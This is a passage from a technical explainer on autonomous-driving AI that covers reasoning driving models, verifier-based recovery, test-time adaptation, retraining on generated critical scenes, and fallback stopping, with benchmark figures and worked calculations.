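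*Alpamayo-R1* reports that in closed-loop simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users than it did with a model that output only paths. The test covered 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each, or 25 minutes of driving. The other road users followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car. NVIDIA excluded any event in which the car had strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded route, because the simulated images become unreliable there. This precaution is reasonable, but it may also remove some failures that begin with an unusual manoeuvre.

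NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 ran in a test car with a delay of 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres. In the released version, which has about 11 billion parameters, generating the reasoning text takes up 78.5% of the computing time, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies generating the path as the next bottleneck once engineers have sped up the reasoning.

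By August 2026, the family consisted of Alpamayo 1 Nano, 1.5 Nano and 2 Super, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026). Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, about three times as many as the earlier models, and can use seven cameras to see all around the car. NVIDIA compared it with 1.5 Nano:

| Test | Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Path error over 6.4 seconds, best of six paths | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
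| Reasoning score | 0.414 | 0.433 |
| Closed-loop score on 913 reconstructed scenes | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

The larger model scored higher on every test, but the gain in path accuracy was only half a centimetre, and the ranges of the closed-loop scores overlap. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, reached 0.502 on the reasoning test. *Alpamayo-R1* defines the closed-loop score as the average number of kilometres between road departures or close encounters. If the definition is unchanged, the newest model had such an event about every 1.5 kilometres in these scenes. The scenes are harder than average traffic, so this figure does not estimate performance on ordinary roads.

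NVIDIA presents 2 Super mainly as a tool for use outside the car. Developers can use it to label recordings, check the plans of smaller models, or train a compact in-car model to reproduce its outputs. This avoids the delay, because the slow reasoning happens before the drive. But the compact model must then handle new scenes without 2 Super, using only what it learned from the training examples.

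Training can also expose a model to the consequences of its actions. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* introduces AlpaGym, a reinforcement-learning framework in which the model drives in simulation and the surrounding vehicles react to it.

### Keeping options open while the reasoner works

Some designs run a slow reasoning model in the car while a fast driving model steers. The reasoning model can run continuously at a low rate or start only when a monitor raises an alarm. *Alpamayo-R1* mentions AdaThinkDrive, a single model that learned when to write out its reasoning and when to act without it. In every design, the car keeps moving while it waits for an answer, so the answer describes a scene that has since changed.

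In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, the planner allows for this delay. The fast anomaly detector triggers the language model and, at the same moment, the planner begins to plan for several possible answers. It computes the normal route and a set of fallback plans, each of which ends somewhere the vehicle can safely remain. This is contingency planning, but the car is waiting for the reasoner instead of for another driver's reaction. If the answer may take up to T seconds and each planning step lasts Δt, the plans have to share their first

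K = ⌈T / Δt⌉

steps. Whatever the language model then chooses, the vehicle can still carry it out.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour approaches an unfamiliar scene, and the last good place to stop is a lay-by 60 metres ahead. If the model's answer is due within 2 seconds, the car can hold its speed, because it will cover 28 metres in that time and need another 24 to stop at 4 m/s². If the answer may take 4.7 seconds, the car would cover 65 metres at that speed and miss the lay-by, so the planner has to slow it down first. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² to 5 metres per second and holds that speed, it will have covered about 37 metres when the answer arrives, and it can still stop or continue.

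The method protects the car only if the detector raises an alarm, the answer arrives in time and the prepared places are safe. The language model can only choose from the prepared options, so it cannot direct the car to a detour that nobody gave the planner. The researchers tested the approach on simulated drones as well as cars.

### AutoAgent0

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that adds checks to an existing driving model and uses a vision-language model to look for an alternative when the checks reject every plan. Its developers, at UCLA and three other American universities, did not retrain the driving models.

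At each planning step, the driving model proposes several paths. Separate perception software then builds its own account of the scene, compares camera and lidar evidence, and can ask the vision-language model whether a doubtful object is real. A rule-based verifier scores every path against this account:

score = C × R × P × (5T + 5E + 2L) / 12

C is 0 if the path leads to a predicted collision. R is 0 if the path ends off the road and 0.5 if it ends on the shoulder. P is 0 if the path leaves too little time to avoid a pedestrian. T is 1 if there is enough time to avoid everyone and 0 otherwise. E measures progress from 0 to 1, and L is 1 if the car ends near the centre of a lane. A path needs a score of at least 0.43 to pass.

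Waiting behind a crossing animal makes no progress but scores (5 + 2) / 12, or about 0.58, so the car may wait. A path that makes full progress but leaves too little time to avoid another vehicle also scores 0.58. That path can pass too, unless the collision check or a separate guard rejects it.

If the verifier rejects every path, the vision-language model receives front-camera images and the reasons for the rejections. It chooses from 15 prepared manoeuvres, including waiting, creeping forward, reversing, passing in the next lane and making a three-point turn. Ordinary software turns the choice into exact paths, and the verifier checks them before the car moves. If all of these paths fail, the model receives the verifier's new reasons and tries a different manoeuvre. If the search finds no acceptable path, the car brakes.

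In one test, Claude Opus 5, the default model, tried to pass to the right of a blockage and failed. It then chose to reverse, which made room for a successful second attempt on the same side. At a *Fail2Drive* wall with a picture of a road on it, the driving model alone crashed, while the same model with AutoAgent0 waited until the wall disappeared and then drove on.

The table gives the success rates on *Fail2Drive*, averaged over three runs.

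| Driving model | Familiar routes, alone | Familiar routes, with AutoAgent0 | Altered routes, alone | Altered routes, with AutoAgent0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 36.3% | 69.0% | 27.6% | 69.0% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% | 85.7% | 52.7% | 81.0% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 95.3% | 75.0% | 85.3% |

BridgeDrive is the most informative case because it had almost no room to improve on familiar routes but still improved by 10.3 percentage points on the altered ones. UniAD and SparseDriveV2 use only cameras. AutoAgent0 gave them a lidar-based detector with newly trained modules for pedestrians and static obstacles, so much of their gain may come from better perception.

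SparseDriveV2's success rate rose by 40.0 percentage points on the behavioural routes, such as those with blocked roads, by 23.3 points where the car had to brake for something unfamiliar, and by 18.0 points where it had to steer around something. It did not change on routes where the new element should have made no difference.

Tests with parts of the system removed show more clearly what the reasoning contributed. Averaged over familiar and altered routes, SparseDriveV2 alone succeeded in 63.4% of runs. Adding only the verifier lowered success to 60.0%, because the car rejected bad paths but had nothing to replace them with. Adding the improved account of the scene raised success to 74.0%, and adding recovery manoeuvres raised it to 83.4%. Picking manoeuvres at random gave 73.0%, so having more manoeuvres available did not help by itself. Letting the vision-language model choose raised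 success to 77.0%, and most of the remaining gain came from telling it why earlier attempts had failed.

Collisions rose from 0.050 per route with braking alone to 0.145 with recovery manoeuvres to move past obstacles, but this was still well below the 0.445 of SparseDriveV2 on its own.

The same researchers adapted the planner with prepared fallbacks from *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* to *Fail2Drive*. On a subset of the routes, the planner lowered SparseDriveV2's average success rate from 63.8% to 48.8%, apparently because it intervened so often that the car made little progress. Adding AutoAgent0's manoeuvres to the planner raised the rate to 61.3%, while AutoAgent0 itself reached 83.8%. These results are weak evidence about the original method, because a rival team adapted it and ran it only once per route, but they suggest that giving the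 car places to stop is not enough in a test that rewards completing the route.

### Several seconds for an answer

All of these gains came from a simulator that pauses while the vision-language model plans a recovery. Across 20 saved scenes, the median response time was 4.69 seconds for Opus 5, 4.36 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 8.89 seconds for Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model running on local hardware. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 65 metres in 4.69 seconds. *AutoAgent0* states that its results do not show that the system would protect a car during an equal delay on the road.

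A five-second delay matters less at a blocked road, where the car has usually stopped or can stop. When an animal runs out, the verifier has to reject the dangerous path without help from the reasoner. The verifier checks a set of paths in about 80 milliseconds, but the driving model and the perception software each took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds on the shared processors in this test.

Accuracy also varied between reasoners. Qwen more often described things that were not in the scene and gave different accounts of the same scene from one moment to the next. On one blocked road, it misjudged the other vehicle's motion, the side to pass on and the drivable area, and the run ended with a collision and a timeout. GPT-6 Astra also misjudged the other vehicle at first, but it braked and waited, which left time to correct the mistake. Across the benchmark, Astra and Opus 5 each succeeded in 83.4% of runs,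 compared with 80.5% for Qwen.

The best combination still failed on about 15% of the altered routes. The developers report that many cars avoided a collision on the steering routes but then stopped permanently, because no prepared manoeuvre fitted the narrow space. Perception was the largest remaining limit. When the simulator supplied a correct description of the scene, SparseDriveV2's average success rose from 83.4% to 90.3%. On NavSafe-∞, a second benchmark with realistic images, AutoAgent0 raised SparseDriveV2's success from 48.8% to 63.6% but made the ride rougher, lowering its comfort score from 93.4 to 76.0.

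### Whether the path follows the reasoning

In AutoAgent0, the vision-language model's choice of manoeuvre affects the car's path because software turns that choice into the path. A vision-language-action model has no such link between its written reasoning and its planned path, so it may describe slowing down for a closed lane and then plan to continue at full speed.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's path matches its reasoning in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. Over two years, they collected 1,000 unusual scenes on real roads, including accidents, closures, construction zones and bad weather, and published them as the KITScenes LongTail dataset. For each scene, a small language network extracted four steering and acceleration actions from the model's reasoning, and a set of rules extracted the same four from its path.

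They also rated each path from 0 to 10 by comparing it with reference paths. A path similar to the expert's can score up to 10, one at the wrong speed up to 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the route instruction up to 4. A crash scores zero. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | All four actions match | Stated actions better, when text and path disagree | Path score | Score if the car carries out the stated actions |
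|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50.3% | 75.8% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| OneVL | 39.1% | 80.0% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9% | 60.5% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| AutoVLA | 28.6% | 86.0% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9% | 46.2% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0% | 37.9% | 5.06 | 4.69 |

Even the most consistent model contradicted its own reasoning in about half of the scenes. The test is strict, since a mismatch on any one of four actions counts as a failure. Alpamayo 2 matched 56% of individual actions, and at that rate all four would match only about 10% of the time if the matches were independent. The method that extracts actions from the text could also misread it and create false mismatches, although it scored 0.95 out of 1 on reworded actions in three languages.

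When Wagner and colleagues used a simple vehicle model to convert the stated actions into motion, eight of the ten models scored better than they had with their own paths. Engineers could build a car this way, so that its reasoning determined its motion. However, the car would also brake for any cyclist that the model described but that wasn't there. The two Alpamayo models, the best planners in the test, also drove worse when they followed their own text.

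Even when the model's reasoning matches its path, the reasoning may not have affected the path, because the model could derive both separately from the images. Wagner and colleagues therefore hid the reasoning from the action expert, the part of Alpamayo that generates the path. Alpamayo 1.5's score rose slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81, and Alpamayo 2's rose from 5.06 to 5.10. When they gradually randomized the reasoning until it was nonsense, the paths got only moderately worse. The action expert probably planned mostly from the images, which it can read directly.

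This result seems to conflict with NVIDIA's finding that reasoning improved Alpamayo-R1's paths, though the two studies tested different versions on different data. One possible explanation is that learning to predict reasons taught the network to represent the important parts of a scene, and that this benefit remains even when the text isn't used during the drive. If so, a developer could train a model on reasons and then skip generating most of the text in the car, which would save most of the computing time.

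Wagner and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models cope better with rare scenes than other end-to-end models. Their scores support this for Alpamayo and OneVL, but AutoVLA scored below UniAD and DMAD, two models that do not reason. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. All these scores come from open-loop tests, and they correlated only moderately (0.59) with a closed-loop driving score.

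People also make mistakes when they explain a car's behaviour. Researchers at MIT and the driving company Motional, writing in *Nature* in 2026, presented a network that explains a vehicle's decisions through concepts people can recognise. It showed that a vehicle had stopped for a different reason from the one its driver assumed. A driver with the wrong explanation may expect the car to stop in a similar scene where the real cause is absent. A model's written reasoning could mislead the driver in the same way if it gives a plausible cause that had no effect on the car's path. Engineers can check by removing the supposed cause from a recorded scene and running the model again, because if the car still stops, something else made it stop.

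## Adapting to new conditions, on the road and between software releases

A written explanation may help a car through one strange scene, but it doesn't change the driving model, so the car can repeat its mistake the next day. Adaptation changes the system itself. A car can adjust some of its parameters within seconds while it drives, or its developer can collect difficult scenes, retrain the model and install the new version weeks later. Adjustment on the road can recover some of the performance that a car loses to noise or fog, but the model needs new examples to learn a new manoeuvre. Most of the evidence that it can learn one this way comes from retraining.

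### How deployed fleets change

Waymo's recall reports describe changes made through software releases, such as its updates for school buses and construction zones. NVIDIA, which supplies driving models, offers its largest Alpamayo model mainly for preparing smaller models before they go into a car.

In these documents, the improvement happens between software releases, but they cover only one fleet and one supplier. They also do not rule out smaller adjustments during a drive, because a recall report only has to describe a defect and its repair.

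Keeping the model's parameters fixed between releases lets developers test each release before any passenger rides with it, and every car then runs the version they tested. If 1,000 cars each changed their own parameters, the fleet would soon contain 1,000 slightly different models that nobody had tested.

### Adjusting a network during the drive

Test-time adaptation updates a model's parameters during use, from unlabelled data. Because no labels show which objects were present or which path was right, the method needs another sign that a change is an improvement. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, November 2026) describes P2-TTA, which combines the model's confidence in what it perceives with a check of its earlier plans against the car's actual motion.

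Entropy measures the lack of confidence. If the model gives a probability q to a statement such as "this object is a pedestrian", the entropy is

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

Using natural logarithms, the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction with probability q is 0.69 at q = 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 0.06 at 99%. Fog and noise push many probabilities towards 50%, which raises the average entropy, and P2-TTA changes the parameters to lower it again.

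For the check on motion, the method runs the model again on the previous frame and reads off where that plan puts the car now. It then measures the distance D to the car's observed position. If the plan predicted 5.0 metres of travel and the car moved 4.2 metres, D is 0.8 metres. The joint loss is

L = L_entropy + λ D²

where λ sets the weight of the motion term and was 1 in the main tests.

P2-TTA changes very few parameters to reduce this loss. Many layers of a driving network rescale their internal signals to a standard average and spread, then multiply each signal by a factor γ and add an offset β. P2-TTA adjusts only γ and β in selected layers, a little like adjusting a screen's contrast and brightness. In UniAD, these are 30,208 of 131.8 million parameters. Fang and colleagues report an average share of 0.11% across six models, but their counts give about 0.011%, apparently because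 they read a figure in parts per thousand as a percentage.

At each frame, an optimiser proposes new values, and the method then limits how far they can move. It keeps a running average θ* of the accepted parameters θ:

θ*_t = 0.8 θ*_(t−1) + 0.2 θ_t

The method keeps each parameter within 0.005 of its previous average. If one γ has a previous average of 1.000 and the optimiser's update would set it to 1.010, the method sets it to 1.005.

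Finally, the method computes D² on the same past frame with the old and the proposed parameters. It keeps the proposed parameters only if they reduce the error. Otherwise it restores the old ones, along with the optimiser's internal state. This test measures agreement with past motion but does not check whether the new parameters make a collision more likely.

The limit on drift is also looser than it looks, because the average moves. If γ in the example keeps rising, the average rises by 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 per frame. Over a recorded scene of about 40 frames, γ can change by about 0.04, but over an hour of driving it could reach almost any value. The main tests restored the original parameters at the start of every scene, so they do not show whether the method stays stable on a long drive.

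### How much performance came back

The main tests used nuScenes, a public set of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore, and added artificial disturbances to the input. The recovery rate is the share of the lost performance that adaptation restores:

recovery = (disturbed − adapted) / (disturbed − clean)

Under the strongest setting of random image noise, UniAD's average path error rose from 0.94 to 1.38 metres. Adaptation reduced it to 1.25 metres, reversing 29.5% of the increase. The table gives the averages for six driving models.

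| Disturbance | Path error recovered | Added collisions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random image noise | 36.4% | 30.0% |
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |
| Position and heading errors with motion blur | 22.0% | 30.4% |

CoIRL-AD inflates the 36.4% average, because it lost only 0.02 metres of accuracy to the noise and recovered 94.8% of that loss. The other five models recovered 24.7% on average. Even after a typical recovery, a model drives much worse than on clear images. UniAD's collision rate, for example, was 0.29% without noise, 0.95% with noise and 0.72% after recovery.

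On data-centre processors, each update took 19.9 milliseconds on average and 47.2 milliseconds for UniAD. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 28 centimetres in 19.9 milliseconds, so the delay would be tolerable if the car's own computer could run the updates as fast.

Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that it needs both halves of the loss. With the motion term alone, UniAD recovered 20.2% of its lost path accuracy, but its collision rate was slightly worse than with no adaptation. The entropy term alone eliminated 18.9% of the added collisions but recovered almost none of the lost path accuracy. Together, the two terms eliminated 34.8% of the added collisions, but this gain vanished when the researchers removed the check that rejects bad updates.

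The motion term also depends on accurate estimates of the car's position and heading. With typical errors of 1 metre in position and 2 degrees in heading, UniAD recovered 57.5% of its path accuracy. It recovered only 3.9% with errors of 2 metres and 5 degrees, and none with errors of 4 metres and 10 degrees.

In a more realistic test with unaltered images, Fang and colleagues trained SparseDrive only on data from Boston and ran it on recordings from three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. Adaptation reduced the path error from 1.06 to 0.90 metres in one district and from 1.32 to 1.25 metres in another. The error in Boston was 0.61 metres.

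These recordings all have the same weakness as evidence for driverless cars. A person drove the car in nuScenes, so the observed position shows what a competent driver chose a moment earlier. P2-TTA is never given the driver's future path, but each comparison still moves the model slightly towards human driving. In a driverless car, the observed motion results from the model's own plans, so the comparison mostly measures how well the car carried them out.

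In the closed-loop tests, the models did drive the car. They covered ten Bench2Drive routes in the CARLA simulator, with strong image noise.

| Model | Driving score, clear | Driving score, noise | Driving score, noise with P2-TTA | Routes with a collision, noise | Routes with a collision, noise with P2-TTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 43.7 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| TCP | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
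| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

All five driving scores rose, which suggests that the method can help without a human at the wheel. The evidence is limited, however. With only ten routes, one avoided collision changes the collision rate by 10 percentage points. Where several configurations were available, Fang and colleagues reported the one with the highest adapted driving score, which favours their method. After adaptation, TransFuser++ collided on three fewer routes, but the number it completed without an infraction did not rise.

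### Clearer perception, same manoeuvres

Noise and fog hide things that the model has already learned to handle. If adaptation makes a pedestrian stand out again, the network can apply the braking it learned from clear images. A road full of hay bales is harder to handle if the training data contain no example of stopping at a blocked road. Better values of γ and β can strengthen or weaken existing responses, but neither part of the loss trains the model to stop.

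Suppose the model detects the bales but plans to continue at 14 metres per second, and the car follows that plan exactly. The observed position matches the plan, so D is close to zero until impact. If the perception module is also confident, the entropy is low as well. The joint loss is then close to its minimum while the car drives towards the bales.

Lower entropy can also make an error worse. Write the probability q as a logit, z = log(q / (1 − q)), which is positive above 50% and negative below it. The slope of the entropy is

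dH/dz = −z q (1 − q)

so a step that reduces the entropy makes a positive z larger and a negative z smaller. If the model gives a mattress a 30% chance of being an obstacle, the step pushes that chance towards zero. At 70%, it would have pushed it towards 100%. In a real network, many objects share the same parameters, so one object does not decide the update. But the general effect is to strengthen whatever the model already leans towards. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that confidence does not guarantee a correct interpretation, and they plan to study when a car should start, pause and resume adaptation.

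Some systems try to add new categories while in use. Lancaster University's announcement *Driverless cars a step closer to our roads* describes a perception system, developed with the carmaker Ford, that compares a scene with stored example images called prototypes. If the scene differs greatly from all of them, the system treats it as unknown and learns from it, so that it can recognise similar scenes later. The announcement includes no accuracy figures. Separate software would still have to decide what the car should do, and it might have no plan for a road blocked by a hay bale even if the perception system had learned to recognise one.

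### Asking an expert

Filos and colleagues developed robust imitative planning, which scores each path with several networks and chooses the path whose lowest score is highest. In their adaptive version, a human expert supplies the action when the networks' scores for a path differ too much. The car then adds the scene and the expert's action to its data and updates the networks.

Suppose the car reaches its first roundabout and the expert shows it how to give way and go round. The networks now have a correct path for a layout missing from their recordings. Entropy and past motion could not have provided that path. At the next roundabout, the networks' predictions should differ less and the car should need less help.

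The method needs a person who can answer the car's question in time. A test driver can take the wheel, but a driverless taxi would have to slow down or stop first. The car also will not ask if all its networks make the same mistake. Learning from a single answer may be unsafe too, because a network that updates on one roundabout could start giving way where it should not.

### Adapting to tyre grip

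A car can adapt to a slippery road without learning a new action, because braking and steering remain the right responses and only their limits change. The friction coefficient μ describes how much grip the tyres have, and the shortest stopping distance from speed v is roughly

d = v² / (2 μ g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 kilometres an hour, this gives about 11 metres for μ = 0.9, a typical value for dry asphalt, and 39 metres for μ = 0.25, which is possible on packed snow. A controller can compare the braking it requested with the deceleration it measured, update its estimate of μ, and lower the car's speed accordingly.

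Gentle driving reveals little about grip. Braking at 2 m/s² shows only that the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.2, which is true on both surfaces. A car can measure the limit only when it needs more grip than the road can give, so it also has to use indirect signs such as temperature, the look of the road or reports from other cars.

Another approach, described in Stanford University's *Stanford Autonomous Car Learns to Handle Unknown Conditions* (2019), is a control system that uses earlier driving experience. Researchers tested it on a racetrack at the limits of friction, in a Volkswagen GTI and an Audi TTS. It performed about as well as an existing automated controller and an experienced racing driver. These results show that a controller can use past experience near the limit of grip, but a racetrack test provides little evidence of how it would handle a sudden patch of ice halfway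 round a bend.

Engineers can check this kind of adaptation more easily than a change to a neural network because μ has a physical meaning and a plausible range. A safety layer can also use μ directly to calculate following distances. However, knowing μ does not help the car recognise a closed lane.

### From fleet logs to new training scenes

Retraining can teach a model new actions if engineers find scenes that call for them. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, records 10,000 hours daily, far more than people can watch. Engineers can instead search the logs for hard braking, requests for remote help, alarms from a monitor, or scenes where several networks disagree.

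False alarms do less harm here than on the road. In the earlier example, where only 9% of the monitor's alarms were correct, a reviewer would look at about 11 clips to find one unfamiliar scene, which takes only some working time.

The search finds only what has already happened to the fleet, and a recording of a failure does not show the right response. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called World Engine that addresses part of this problem. It finds events in the logs where a model is likely to fail, turns them into interactive simulations, varies the behaviour of those involved, and trains the model further by reinforcement learning.

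*CriticalScenes*, published in November 2026, describes software that adds danger to recordings of ordinary driving. The software reconstructs a recorded street in 3D, with each vehicle as a separate, movable object. It picks a point that the recorded car will reach in 5 to 15 seconds and looks for another vehicle that the cameras captured from enough angles to draw convincingly. It then computes a drivable path that brings this vehicle to the same point at the same moment.

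Each scene also needs a correct driving response. The software searches for a path that swerves around the threat and rejoins the route, or for a braking profile that stops the car in time. It then renders the views from all cameras, and a second program repairs damaged parts of the images. Theocharous and colleagues obtained 188 usable scenes from 53 recorded streets, and each scene took about 20 minutes to process.

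Researchers retrained UniAD and SparseDrive on 100 generated scenes mixed with 100 ordinary ones, changing only the motion-prediction and planning parts. SparseDrive normally chooses from 18 basic path shapes, so they added nine evasive shapes taken from the generated data.

| Test | UniAD before | UniAD after | SparseDrive before | SparseDrive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out generated scenes, path error at 3 s | 16.77 m | 1.99 m | 1.97 m | 2.39 m |
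| Held-out generated scenes, collision rate at 3 s | 9.64% | 3.63% | 10.82% | 7.69% |
| Ordinary driving, path error at 3 s | 1.77 m | 1.73 m | 0.95 m | 1.62 m |
| Ordinary driving, collision rate at 3 s | 1.01% | 0.96% | 0.23% | 0.34% |
| NeuroNCAP, closed-loop collision rate | 66.7% | 65.2% | 52.7% | 28.2% |

UniAD learned to reproduce the escape paths in the held-out scenes, but its driving hardly improved. In NeuroNCAP, it hit stationary vehicles less often and oncoming ones slightly more often. SparseDrive's paths moved further from the reference paths, but it nearly halved its collisions. Adding its new path shapes without retraining raised the collision rate to 57.0%. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that the ready-made evasive shapes made the new examples easier to use, but they did not test this.

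The closed-loop test rendered its scenes with a different method from the one used for the training data, so SparseDrive had not simply adapted to one graphic style. But its closed-loop results peaked after two of the five rounds of training and then got worse, and the researchers report results for the version from the peak. If they used the same test to choose that version, the 28.2% probably makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

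### Scenes made for one planner

A test that puts another vehicle on a collision course with the self-driving car may not expose a particular driving model's weaknesses. Seyam and colleagues, whose October 2026 analysis traced most crashes in NeuroNCAP to planning, searched for those weaknesses directly. Their software adjusts the other vehicle's acceleration and steering, tracks how the self-driving car's planned path changes, and searches for the motion most likely to cause a crash.

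With a camera-based model, every attempt would require new video from six cameras, and searching for 50 scenes this way would take roughly 4,300 hours of processor time. The search therefore used a surrogate, a stand-in for the driving model that contains an exact copy of its planning layers. A small added network converts the true positions of vehicles and lanes into signals like those the planning layers normally receive from the cameras. The search then took about 30 hours, and rendering the 50 chosen scenes took another 70.

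For each attack, a geometric program searches for an escape path that keeps the car on the road and clear of everyone else. If no path clears the attacker by 4 metres after a reaction time of one second, the program rejects the scene. This filter removed 15% of the attacks and kept the model from training on crashes it could not have avoided.

After retraining, SparseDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP fell from 28.0% to 12.2%, and DiffusionDrive's fell by about half. Retraining SparseDrive on 50 scripted scenes with stationary and oncoming vehicles instead reduced its rate to 17.9%. These figures cannot be compared with those in *CriticalScenes*, where SparseDrive collided in 52.7% of runs without retraining.

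Training on scenes made for one model helped the other less. Training DiffusionDrive on its own scenes cut its collision rate by 18.3 percentage points, while training it on SparseDrive's cut the rate by 6.7 points. Most of the attacks found against DiffusionDrive were vehicles cutting in, while those against SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and sudden braking ahead. A developer would probably have to repeat the search for attacks after each large change to a model, because the new version may fail in different ways.

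The surrogate missed about half of the collisions that the real models had on ordinary recordings, so the search probably overlooks some weaknesses. More importantly for unknown situations, both methods generate threats only from vehicles. They train a model to respond to rare behaviour by familiar objects, and neither study tested whether this helps with hay bales, floods or a police officer's hand signals.

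### Checking for lost skills

Training a network on new scenes can overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model that has just been trained on 50 emergency swerves might start swerving around harmless parked cars. Both research teams tried to prevent this by leaving perception unchanged and mixing ordinary driving into the training data. In the work by Seyam and colleagues, generated scenes made up only about 14% of the samples.

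The results on ordinary driving were mostly reassuring. With the surrogate method, SparseDrive's average path error rose from 0.609 to 0.668 metres, and DiffusionDrive's from 0.574 to 0.580. In *CriticalScenes*, however, SparseDrive's error three seconds ahead rose by about 70%. Straying farther from the human driver's path is not necessarily dangerous, but SparseDrive's collision rate on ordinary driving rose too.

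Small changes in collision rates are hard to interpret. Seyam and colleagues report that SparseDrive's collision rate on ordinary driving fell from 0.094% to 0.088%. In a test set of about 5,100 samples, either rate corresponds to only about five collisions at any one moment of the plan. A developer would need about 23,500 independent test scenes for each software version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had doubled a failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

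That calculation covers only one of the many skills a release can damage. Waymo's school-bus error arose when new predictions interacted with an older rule, so a developer who tested only the predictions could have missed it. Tests for lost skills therefore have to rerun old scenes through the whole system, including scenes that seem unrelated to the update.

### Whether enough miles would cover the long tail

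Large fleets have an advantage in learning from rare events because they encounter them more often. Most human drivers would encounter an event that occurs once in 10 million miles at most once in their lives, but a fleet that drives a million miles a day encounters it about every ten days. After retraining, every car in the fleet can benefit from what one car recorded. The advantage is greatest for events that recur in a similar form, such as stopped school buses.

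The benefit of more driving shrinks further along the tail. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a fleet that had driven 100 million miles still met a new kind of event about every 10,000 miles, and after a billion miles it would meet one about every 11,000. Ten times as much driving would lower the rate by only about 9%, because nearly all the remaining kinds are so rare that the fleet has still met few of them. The example assumes a very long tail, and nobody knows the true distribution, but nobody can establish from a fleet's record of past events that the tail is short.

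Supporters of fleet learning can reply that a model does not need an example of every kind of obstacle. If it learns from thousands of obstacles to stop for anything solid, it should stop for its first hay bale. This is the strongest form of the claim, and it depends more on what the model learns than on how many miles the fleet drives. In *Fail2Drive*, the models often learned narrower cues, such as a warning sign or a human-like shape. More recordings with the same cues would not necessarily correct that, but a few scenes showing the cue and the obstacle separately might.

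The retraining experiments support choosing scenes carefully. Seyam and colleagues also retrained DiffusionDrive on 50 scenes in which the car recovered from a disturbance to its own path. The model's collision rate fell to 34.7%, compared with 19.2% after retraining on 50 scenes aimed at its weaknesses. The comparison shows that the number of scenes is a poor measure of their value, though it does not show what millions of recorded miles would achieve.

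Fleet data also arrive too late to help the first car that meets a new situation. Waymo's construction-zone update reached the whole fleet more than two months after the first incidents. A developer can shorten that delay by restricting where the cars drive, as Waymo did, but the first car still has to handle the situation with the software it already has.

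## Fallback: stopping safely and asking people for help

When a vehicle meets a situation its software cannot handle, it needs a way to stop without creating a new danger, and often needs advice from a person elsewhere. Robotaxi and truck operators provide both, but these measures can go wrong. In San Francisco in 2023, a car worsened a pedestrian's injuries by moving out of traffic after a crash, and in 2025, stationary cars blocked junctions there during a power cut.

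### From trigger to recovery

A fallback can begin when a component fails, the vehicle reaches the edge of its operational design domain, the planner finds no path that passes its safety checks, or a collision occurs. A monitor's alarm can also trigger a fallback, although the first response to an alarm is usually mild.

The system then has to choose a manoeuvre. Slowing down keeps other options open. Stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes and a view of the road ahead, but other drivers may hit the car or queue behind it. Pulling over takes the car out of traffic, but it requires working steering, free space and a view of what is beside the car. Leaving the road, for example by a motorway exit, usually gives the safest place to stop but requires the most driving.

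The fallback manoeuvre should end in a minimal risk condition, usually a stable stop. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that "minimal" is an overstatement, because the stop only has to reduce the risk of a crash and other options may be safer.

Recovery follows when the obstacle clears, a remote helper approves a way forward, or someone drives or tows the vehicle away.

A simple formula shows why the best manoeuvre depends on how long recovery takes:

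R = r + h × t

Here r is the probability that the manoeuvre itself causes a crash, h is the probability per minute that another vehicle hits the stopped car, and t is the number of minutes until recovery. Suppose stopping in a motorway lane has r = 0.00001 and h = 0.0001, while pulling onto the shoulder with a damaged sensor has r = 0.0002 and h = 0.000001. With these invented numbers, stopping in the lane is safer if help arrives within about two minutes. If help takes 20 minutes, stopping in the lane is about nine times as risky as pulling over.

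### Stopping before anyone answers

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour, when its planner runs out of safe paths. If the brakes act after a delay of 0.5 seconds and slow the car at 5 m/s², the stopping distance is

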